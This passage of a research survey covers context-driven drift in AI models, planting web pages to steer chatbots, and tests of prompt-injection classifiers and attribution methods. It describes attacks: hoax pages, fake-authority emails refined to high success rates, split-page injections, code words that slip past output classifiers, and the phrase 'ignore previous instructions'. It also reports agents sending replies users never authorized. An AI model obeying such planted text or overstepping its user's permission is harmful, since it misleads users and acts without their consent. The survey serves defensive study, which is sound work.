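Each figure is uncertain by up to about 0.5 points either way, so only the large differences are meaningful. Three of the models had drifted by step 25 and changed little afterward. Sonnet 4.6 drifted between steps 5 and 25, but there are no measurements in between to show whether it did so gradually or suddenly. A monitor that looks only for drift that grows with session length would miss this pattern.

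Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern across all 57 sessions. Its gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly after that. However, most of the snapshots taken at these checkpoints contained a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so later snapshots weren't longer than earlier ones. There was also almost no growth (0.01 points) in a run with complete contexts, but the margin of error, about 0.18 points either way, was as large as Sonnet 5's average gap.

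Summarizing the context did not reliably reset the drift. When a session gets too long, the coding tool replaces the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03. But in the session that all 23 models continued, the researchers took the "after" snapshot 100 steps after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 needed at most 25 steps to drift the first time, so it could have returned to its default and drifted again before that snapshot.

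The drift didn't depend on what happened in a particular session either. Shuffled and unrelated sessions changed Sonnet 5's score by almost the same amount as the real session, differing by less than 0.02 points. This fits the theory of context as evidence, since any record of informal coding work suggests a speaker who will casually name a favorite language.

The length of the earlier context seems to matter too. Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower after real sessions than with no earlier context, but only 0.20 points lower than after mock Latin. Mock Latin alone therefore lowered the score by about 0.48 points, or 70% of the full drop.

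### A reminder and its placebos

The researchers also tried to restore the default manner by inserting one short exchange before the question. In it, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then gives an example of a one-line command. The placebo exchanges had the same structure but dealt with other things, such as converting kilometers to meters. These are the results for Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

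| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo exchanges (three versions) | 1.90–2.16 |
| Reminder exchange | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and a half of the reminder's improvement, so part of the reminder's effect is a general reset that any brief, orderly exchange can cause. On tasks with a strict output format, the reminder had no clear advantage over the placebos. Sonnet 5 passed 82% of these tasks after a session alone, 90% with the reminder and 89% with a placebo.

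The rest of the improvement may only show that the model followed an instruction. The reminder states that the model has no preferences, and several of the test questions ask for a preference.

After the reminder, Sonnet 5's score stayed close to the maximum for 100 further messages, whereas the persona reminders that Leins and colleagues tested wore off within a few turns. The trained default, which this reminder restores, is probably easier to maintain than the unusual character their reminders had to sustain.

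### A measure of manner

*ContextEcho* measures how a model talks about itself and warns against using the results to rank models by safety. Naming a favorite language is harmless, and some developers may prefer that answer. Almost all the models answered simple factual questions as well after the session as after filler. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" also showed little drift.

The score also depends on the judge. Sonnet 5's average gap over all the sessions was 0.165 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge but −0.116 with a GPT judge, which would mean that real sessions made Sonnet 5 slightly more reserved. Combining five judges gave a gap of 0.037, or about 1% of the scale. Large gaps are more trustworthy. When two judges scored 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82. Among the newest models tested, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01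 for GPT-6, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

Some practical effects can be measured without a judge. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Opus 4.1 typically wrote nearly eight times as much after the session as after filler. Its answers about itself had hardly changed, so a persona score can miss a change that matters to a programmer. Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect when the instructions specified the exact output.

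The score also differs from measurements taken inside models. Pushing Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis raised its projection onto that axis but did not improve its score.

### What companies report about long conversations

Companies can observe their products in millions of conversations, but they publish selected examples and percentages, usually without the underlying counts. Their statements are good evidence that a problem occurs in real use, but readers can't reliably estimate from them how common it is.

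In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The Bing team explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, so each new session had to start with a cleared context. About 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Days later, the team attributed the limits to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find.

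Those models are long obsolete, and the announcements give too little detail to identify the cause of the failures. A cap is also a crude remedy. It limits how much context can build up, but Haiku 4.5's manner had changed by the fifth message of the coding session, halfway to Bing's cap.

OpenAI described a more serious problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. The wording is slightly misleading, because the training stays intact and only its influence on the model's replies weakens. OpenAI did not say how often the safeguards fail or at what length the problem starts.

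In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the desired behavior. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder.

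OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the latest changes, which train the model to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others.

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the update. But if the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before, since it can't exceed 100%. That is well below the 95% reported seven months earlier, probably because OpenAI designed the newer tests around difficult cases, so the two figures can't show a trend.

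The same update introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT consults when there is a serious safety concern. These notes are also context, so a note that a user recently talked about self-harm should make the model more careful with a question that looks ordinary by itself. This is a deliberate and beneficial use of the same process that can cause drift, and it carries a similar risk. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken one could make ChatGPT wary of a user without good reason.

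### Planting a page on the open web

Journalists have tested whether an ordinary web page can change a chatbot's answers. Thomas Germain of the BBC describes the best-known test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain wrote an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first and based the ranking on a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact.

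Germain had invented the contest, so the chatbots could not have learned about it anywhere else. This makes the test better evidence of cause and effect than many tests with real products. Germain also invented a list of traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the topic during the conversation, Google's AI summary described two of the made-up officers.

The test was also about as easy as possible. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject, so the page had no competition. Futurism reports that Claude wasn't fooled. Some other chatbots suggested that the ranking might be a joke, until Germain added a line to the page denying that it was satire.

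In a later attempt, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that ranked her first in a newer contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain thinks this happened because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article called it false. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that extra sources make a planted claim more effective, and it suggests that reporting on a hoax can strengthen it.

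*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a larger test. The researchers invented ten harmless topics and published a post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. Every post contained a distinctive detail that would show whether an answer had used the post. Every day for a week, the researchers asked ten AI search services three questions about each topic, which gave 210 answers per topic.

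The results varied widely by service and topic. For an invented abstract concept, 36% of the answers cited one of the posts and 35% repeated a distinctive detail, but four of the ten services did neither. DeepSeek never cited a post on any topic. One topic had no effect, apparently because the services misread its name. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools that search the English-language web cited the abstract concept, while most of the other topics weren't picked up.

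The researchers counted a topic as a success if at least one of its 210 answers cited a post or repeated a detail. That is a reasonable way to test whether planting can work, but it is little help in estimating the risk to someone who asks once. The questions were also about things that only the researchers had written about, so these rates don't apply to well-covered subjects.

Real cases are harder to interpret. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing a ProPublica investigation when an AI search answer seemed to reveal something major that the reporting had missed. The answer came from the fictional website of a real company. The site described a multinational oil storage business, but its phone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Elliott could not have learned from the AI answer alone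 whether the site was a fraud, a joke or a mistake.

Intent matters for enforcement as well. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, although Google says this only clarifies existing rules. Germain mentions an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. Such a list could be spam or the company's honest opinion.

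### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected case of planting involves a network of websites called Pravda. According to the Axios article *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It concluded that the network's main purpose was to influence chatbots, not human readers.

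Other researchers put more weight on gaps in search results, called *data voids*. When hardly anyone has written about a topic, a chatbot that searches the web will find the few pages that exist, whoever wrote them. If this is the main cause, false answers should be common on obscure topics and in languages with few reliable sources, and rare where coverage is good.

The articles steer the model without instructions if they reach it through a search. If they affect it through training data instead, they change its weights, and removing them from search results won't undo that change.

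NewsGuard's later figures suggest that search plays a large part. NewsGuard (2025) found that leading chatbots spread false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025. The Decoder reports that the rate was 18% a year earlier, and that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search. The share of answers that corrected the false claim must therefore have risen from about 51% to 65%. Web search seems to have increased both errors and corrections. These figures cover false news claims in general, not just those from the Pravda network.

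The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each. The researchers chose the topics for their lack of coverage, so these rates describe chatbots where they are most vulnerable.

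Broader tests have found that chatbots repeat false claims at much lower rates. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly rejected false claims spread by foreign states and did better than ordinary search engines. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots but still rejected most of the claims. This doesn't necessarily contradict NewsGuard's earlier result, since a chatbot that repeats a third of false claims still doesn't repeat most of them.

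The think tank Demos studied a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the study's results for 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them.

The strongest evidence that search matters comes from the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO research center, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

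The data-void explanation predicts the large difference between languages, but a campaign aimed at Russian speakers would also produce one. The lack of a rise is evidence against a late surge of propaganda, but not against a network that publishes at a steady rate all year. A citation also doesn't show that the answer was false, because an assistant may cite a source to rebut it.

The two explanations are compatible, since someone can fill a data void on purpose. The Global Disinformation Index itself says that adversaries can create and exploit voids. A chatbot's answers can show which pages it used, but proving intent requires evidence about the publisher. The network's effect is easier to measure. Researchers could ask the chatbot the same questions twice, once with ordinary search results and once with the network's pages removed, and compare how often it gives a false answer.

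## Tests of detectors that read the text

A company whose agent reads thousands of web pages can't investigate every publisher, but it can filter what the agent reads. The usual filter is an *injection classifier*, a small model that reads each incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. In the experiments with planted reviews, two of these classifiers let most of the false safety warnings through. Tests from 2026 help explain why, and also show that many classifiers miss ordinary injected commands.

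### How an injection classifier works

Developers train a classifier by collecting examples of attacks and harmless text, labeling them, and adjusting a small language model until it predicts the labels. The classifier then scores each new text from 0 to 1. The company using it chooses a threshold and blocks every text that scores higher. The classifier has no definition of an attack beyond its examples, so it learns whatever separates the two groups, which could be a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" or the formatting of the collection that the attacks came from.

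Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless text, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

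AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers. But a company has to pick a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in this example would catch one of the two attacks and block one of the three harmless texts.

### When attacks are rare

A filter's false alarms can far outnumber its correct alerts, because almost everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is manipulative, and that a filter catches 90% of the manipulative documents but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, 100 are manipulative, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 harmless documents, so only about 0.2% of its alerts are correct.

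The table shows how the result changes if the filter still catches 90% of manipulative documents but raises fewer false alarms:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million documents | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

These numbers are illustrative, and in practice a stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks. But *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that even a modest false-alarm rate can make a filter unusable, because harmless prompts often make up most of real traffic.

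A filter whose alerts are nearly all wrong can still reduce risk. In the 5% example, the share of manipulative documents among those that reach the agent falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 95,000. The filter also removes 5% of the harmless documents. If the agent reads 20 documents for each task and the errors are independent, it will lose at least one harmless document in 64% of tasks. This may be acceptable if the agent can read another page instead, but not if it needs the missing document, such as an invoice it has to pay.

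### Commands in unfamiliar places

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection classifiers on the kind of text that agents receive. Two of the three test sets came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents doing office work and customer service. For the first two, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a language model, once with a command planted in the data and once without the command. Liu counted a tool output as injected if the planted command had changed it. The third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with inserted commands.

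Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each set. These are the shares of injected texts that five of the classifiers caught:

| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
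| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A company that chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every command in AgentDojo. PIGuard scores high on BIPIA because its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA texts, which have the same format as the test texts but contain none of the test commands.

Training on a particular command helped much less. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 commands that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with one of those commands and 55.8% of the outputs with a command that was not in its training data. The classifier seems to detect a type of document more than an attack.

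At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between none and over 90% of the harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. False-alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two simulations, but detection rates were not. A company can therefore learn a lot by running a classifier on its own agent's harmless traffic, without needing any examples of attacks.

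*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem with a classifier whose F1 score on familiar data was above 0.98. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The classifier still blocked about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from an outside source.

The way researchers assemble training data encourages these failures. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, including six that contained only attacks and five that contained only harmless text. A classifier can label every text in those eleven correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test data came from the same datasets as the training data, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Fomin's classifiers used a model's activations, not the text, but a classifier that reads the text could take the same shortcut.

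Classifiers can also be very confident when they are wrong. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three classifiers so that each flagged about 1% of a collection of harmless prompts, then tested them at those thresholds on several kinds of attack. The classifiers missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the classifier and the kind of attack. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less, so sending borderline cases to a human reviewer would not have helped.

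A standard calibration test can hide these errors because it compares a classifier's scores with the actual frequency of attacks, averaged over all texts. If the classifier confidently misses ten attacks among 10,000 texts, those misses add at most 0.001 to the average error. Biswas found a classifier with an overall error of only 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone.

To find out what the classifiers were responding to, Biswas separately varied whether a command sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The scores depended mainly on harmful-sounding content. Placing a command in a document, which makes it an indirect injection, did not raise the score and sometimes lowered it. This helps explain why planted reviews pass these filters so easily. A false complaint about a taxi driver contains no command and sounds no more dangerous than a true one.

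### Emails that claim permission

All of these tests used explicit commands. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead tested classifiers on emails containing false claims about what an assistant may do. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in one clause. One email in each pair contained a claim of authority that the user had never given, such as a reference to a company policy allowing the assistant to send confirmations. The other contained a neutral statement that an automated reply would be fine.

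Both versions used words such as "assistant", so a classifier couldn't separate them by those words. Neither contained the usual language of injected commands. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. A score of 0.43 means that Prompt Guard tended to rate the neutral version as slightly more suspicious, and with this many emails, the difference from 0.5 is probably not random.

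These two classifiers don't detect claims of authority, but a new classifier trained on these pairs would probably do much better, because the claims share words about policies and approvals. It would also flag genuine approvals, since they use the same words.

The classifiers also lacked the user's request to the assistant, which they needed to determine whether sending a confirmation was right.

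Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian next tested whether training the agent itself would work better. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. These are the shares of cases in which each model sent a reply:

| What the user had authorized | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
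| Reading only | False authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replying | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replying | False authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorized replies than the model it was based on. The false claim of authority added only about three or four percentage points to either model's rate. Most of the unauthorized replies would have happened without it, so the main problem was the models doing more than the user asked.

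The experiment may also exaggerate this problem. The system prompt told the assistant to send an email directly whenever that was appropriate and not to ask the user first, which ruled out the safest response to an unclear request. Even the neutral emails invited an automated reply, which put some pressure on the assistant to send one.

SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave both models 4,300 emails containing commands written by people and asked them to summarize the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the commands, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. SecAlign may have learned to ignore suspicious text without mentioning it, which protects the agent from the command but doesn't alert the user to the attempted attack.

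Newer models resisted the original emails well, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 sending an unauthorized reply to fewer than 1% of them. But when a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the emails using feedback on each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The successful emails generally misrepresented who had given permission. The same emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Each scenario allowed up to 45 attempts, so the 96.7% rate applies to a persistent attacker who can see how the agent responds. The transfer to other models is more worrying, because an attacker could practice on one agent and then send a single email to another.

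### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that no filter can fully solve this problem. Their explanation draws on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to this theory, whether information should be shared depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but shouldn't send them to the patient's employer.

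An agent's actions depend on context in the same way. Sending a contract to a supplier is appropriate if the user has approved it and inappropriate if not. An attacker can therefore try to give the agent a false picture of the context. The argument has three steps:

1. For any action, an attacker can make a claim that would justify the action if it were true.
2. The agent lacks the evidence to check the claim before it has to decide.
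3. A true claim and a false one therefore look the same to the agent, so any fixed rule must treat them alike.

As in the earlier example of the refund email, the rule will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

The claim that any action can be made to look appropriate is plausible for routine actions, such as confirming a meeting, but less convincing for extreme ones. For example, a company could forbid its assistant to send the entire payroll to an outside address, whatever anyone says. This rule would cause harm only if a legitimate request of that kind arrived, and the company may be confident that none will.

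Attackers can also lie about consequences instead of permission, for example by claiming that the company will lose an important client unless the assistant replies today. A system that checks permissions wouldn't detect this. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian restricted their attacking model to arguments like this, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-5.2, but often broke this restriction by also falsely claiming that the user had agreed.

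The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents lack evidence, because they can often check what they are told, for example with a digital signature or by asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but point out that each method covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing new claims. An assistant that asks the user about every email also saves the user very little work.

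Earlier requests can provide useful evidence even without a formal check. In another experiment, a user allowed a colleague to make certain kinds of request, and the colleague then asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests when there were no earlier requests, but only 7% after up to ten legitimate requests from the same colleague. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro (from 32.2% to 24.2%) and GPT-5.4 (from 36.2% to 24.5%). All three still carried out more than 90% of in-scope requests, so they hadn't just become less willing to act.

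The paper proves only the third step, and its case for the first two is informal. Even if all three hold, a filter can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. The filter in the base-rate example, for instance, removes nine out of ten manipulative documents. The argument rules out a perfect filter, but a company choosing a defense needs to know how many attacks a filter stops and how much legitimate work it blocks.

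OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports from experience with real attacks that filters don't usually catch fully developed ones, which increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other. Spotting such an attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

### Judging one message at a time

Some of that context is available in the rest of the conversation, but many safety classifiers judge each message separately. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) shows how much this can matter for detecting assistants that manipulate customers by exploiting a vulnerability. The researchers paired each pushy reply with two versions of a customer's message that differed only in one sentence, a disclosure by the customer. For most replies, that sentence determined whether the reply counted as manipulative.

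A classifier trained on these pairs had an AUROC of 0.586 when given only the customer's message, 0.509 when given only the reply, and 0.956 when given both. The classifier was therefore good enough for the task, but neither message alone contained the information it needed. The test was artificial, since AI judges considered only 14.3% of the altered pairs natural, but the AUROC was just as high on the pairs they judged natural.

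Including earlier messages can also reduce false alarms. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026), a detector that scored each user message alone classified 77.2% of the conversations correctly and wrongly flagged 51.2% of the harmless ones. When the same detector scored each message together with the earlier ones, its accuracy rose to 89.3% and its false-alarm rate fell to 22%.

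Part of this improvement may arise because Qiu and Li set the threshold using complete prompts, which are more like an accumulated conversation than a single message. The attacks were also spread over several messages and disguised with word-substitution codes, so a single message often made little sense without the others. The gain could be smaller for conversations in ordinary language.

In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested classifiers on 1,000 plain five-turn conversations that they wrote about personal relationships. The user wanted help manipulating someone in half of them and protection from manipulation in the rest. Without a filter, four models gave harmful help in an average of 41% of all the conversations. Three general classifiers that judged one turn at a time reduced this to 27%, 39% and 40%. HRGuard, which keeps a running total of the risk, reduced it to 2%.

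HRGuard had other advantages in this comparison, though. It uses rules written specifically for manipulation in relationships, and the researchers told it which users were the manipulators. The experiment shows that the general classifiers missed most of the harm, but it doesn't show how much of HRGuard's advantage comes from remembering earlier turns.

A classifier can also fail when it reads the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) studied conversations that become harmful although each message seems acceptable alone. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, separated harmful conversations from harmless ones almost perfectly when the researchers had generated both from templates. On conversations with attacks written by people, its AUROC fell to 0.695, while another classifier, Qwen3Guard, reached 0.997.

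Even the second test may have been too easy for Qwen3Guard. The harmful conversations came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from ordinary chats, so a classifier could do well by recognizing dangerous topics. Mishra and colleagues also found that every gradual attack in the original collection had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so counting the messages was enough for a perfect score.

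The best evidence from a system built for real use comes from Anthropic. Its earlier safeguards used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Attackers got around them by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The output classifier didn't have access to the input, so the coded output looked harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the conversation that led to it.

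People hired to attack the earlier system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, and two in 226,000 queries to the system with the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as cutting successful attacks by more than half. But at the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up only about four, so finding two could easily be luck. A later version, which also read both sides of the conversation, had five in 569,000 queries. That makes a real improvement more likely, although the later version also used newer classifiers.

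The later version also shows how a company can limit false alarms. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a more accurate one, which decides whether to block them, so the first classifier can raise many false alarms without interrupting the user. Anthropic's final system, which also monitors activations, flagged 0.05% of real traffic. However, these safeguards look for help with weapons, which is a much clearer target than a biased review or a false approval.

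An attacker can also spread manipulation over several documents instead of several messages. Chang and colleagues describe attacks that divide their instructions between two web pages. A filter that checks each page separately may let both through, and the agent then combines them. Pages without instructions could work the same way. One might say that a clinic has moved, and another might give a false new address. A filter that read both pages together could detect the connection, but it would still need to know the clinic's real address to recognize the false one.

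## Detection that looks beyond the text: effects, trajectories and sources

A detector can look beyond a text's wording by measuring how the text changes the model's answers, following the course of a whole conversation, or checking who made a claim and whether anyone else supports it.

### Asking with and without the text

The simplest test for steering is the before-and-after comparison researchers use to measure it. To check a comment about a ferry line, a tester can ask the model which line to take, several times each with and without the comment in its context, and compare the answers. *ContextEcho* makes a similar comparison with copies of coding sessions. The test doesn't depend on wording, so it can detect a false claim as easily as a command.

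Because a model's answers vary, the test needs enough samples to separate an effect from chance. If the model makes a choice with probability p₁ without the text and p₂ with it, each condition needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the texts that have no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 10% to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97.

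| Change in the choice | Samples per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | about 20 |
| 10% to 25% | about 100 |
| 10% to 15% | about 700 |
| 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |

Strong attacks can therefore be detected with few samples. The false safety warnings written by Zendel and colleagues raised the share of answers recommending the attacker's listing from 0.7% to 60.4%, and ten samples per condition would usually reveal a change that large. A slight bias takes hundreds of times as many samples to find, although it could matter a lot in a product that answers millions of questions.

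The number of runs needed also grows with the number of documents. Suppose an agent has read 20 pages, and an investigator wants to know whether any one of them raised the rate of a particular choice from 10% to 25%. That takes 100 runs with all the pages and 100 with each page removed, or 2,100 in total. Even if none of the pages had any effect, a 5% false-alarm rate would on average implicate one of them. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests fixes this, but requires about 185 runs per condition. A company could do this when it audits a product or investigates a complaint, but not for every question a user asks.

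### Tracing an answer to its causes

Anyone who can read a model's probabilities directly can avoid most of the sampling. Methods for *context attribution* use these probabilities to find which parts of the context led the model to write a particular statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish attribution, which looks for the passage that caused a statement, from citation, which points to a passage that supports it. If a model misreads a timetable and gives the wrong departure time, the timetable caused the answer but doesn't support it.

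The most obvious method is *leave-one-out*, which removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. ContextCite instead removes a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and records the probability of the original answer. After repeated trials, it fits a linear formula that predicts the answer's log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure favors weights of zero and therefore needs few trials. In one published example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

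Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted commands in the context and found that ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They didn't test planted claims without commands.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested methods for attributing a model's answer to the texts in its context. For each question, they seeded a large database with five texts supporting the same false answer. The system retrieved 50 texts, and when the model gave the false answer, they used each method to pick out the five texts most responsible. Their own method, TracLLM, scores groups of texts, keeps the most influential groups, splits them in half and repeats this until each group contains a single text.

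*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same laboratory, scores each text by the attention its five most-attended tokens receive while the model generates its answer. When several texts support the same answer, the attention is split among them and each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the texts, so that if five texts were planted, a selection includes only two of them on average.

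The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions:

| Method | Planted texts found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| ContextCite, with 500 removals | 74–83% | 102–180 |
| Giving the model each text alone | 76–87% | about 2 |
| TracLLM | 79–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 |

The best methods can thus fairly quickly find false claims that contain no command. But the planted texts were probably easier to trace than real reviews, because they opened with the user's question so that the search would retrieve them.

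A more basic limit is that somebody must already know the answer is wrong. In these tests, every method returned five texts for every answer it examined, so given an honest answer, it would return five honest texts. The methods help investigate a known failure, but they don't detect failures by themselves.

### Influence spread over many texts

Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts supported each other. If five reviews report the same broken boards at a surf school, removing one leaves four, and the model's answer hardly changes. Each review therefore scores close to zero, although together they determined the answer.

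Leave-one-out tests, which remove one piece of the context at a time, can miss a source when the model can get the same information elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents in which a fact appears more than once. For 41–56% of the items tested, covering one copy made it look unnecessary, even though covering every copy changed the answer. A model may also have learned the fact in training, so it can answer without the passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution methods can tell if a claim came from a retrieved passage or from training. Leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, another attribution method, scored 0.507 on the only model reported.

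Random removal only partly solves this. If the context contains five copies of a claim, removing a random half of the context removes all five only once in 32 trials on average, so 64 trials would include about two without the claim. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) measures how the probability of an agent's action changes as each step of a long run is added, and also when each step is removed. The first copy of a claim would get most of the credit when steps are added in order, but little when each is removed.

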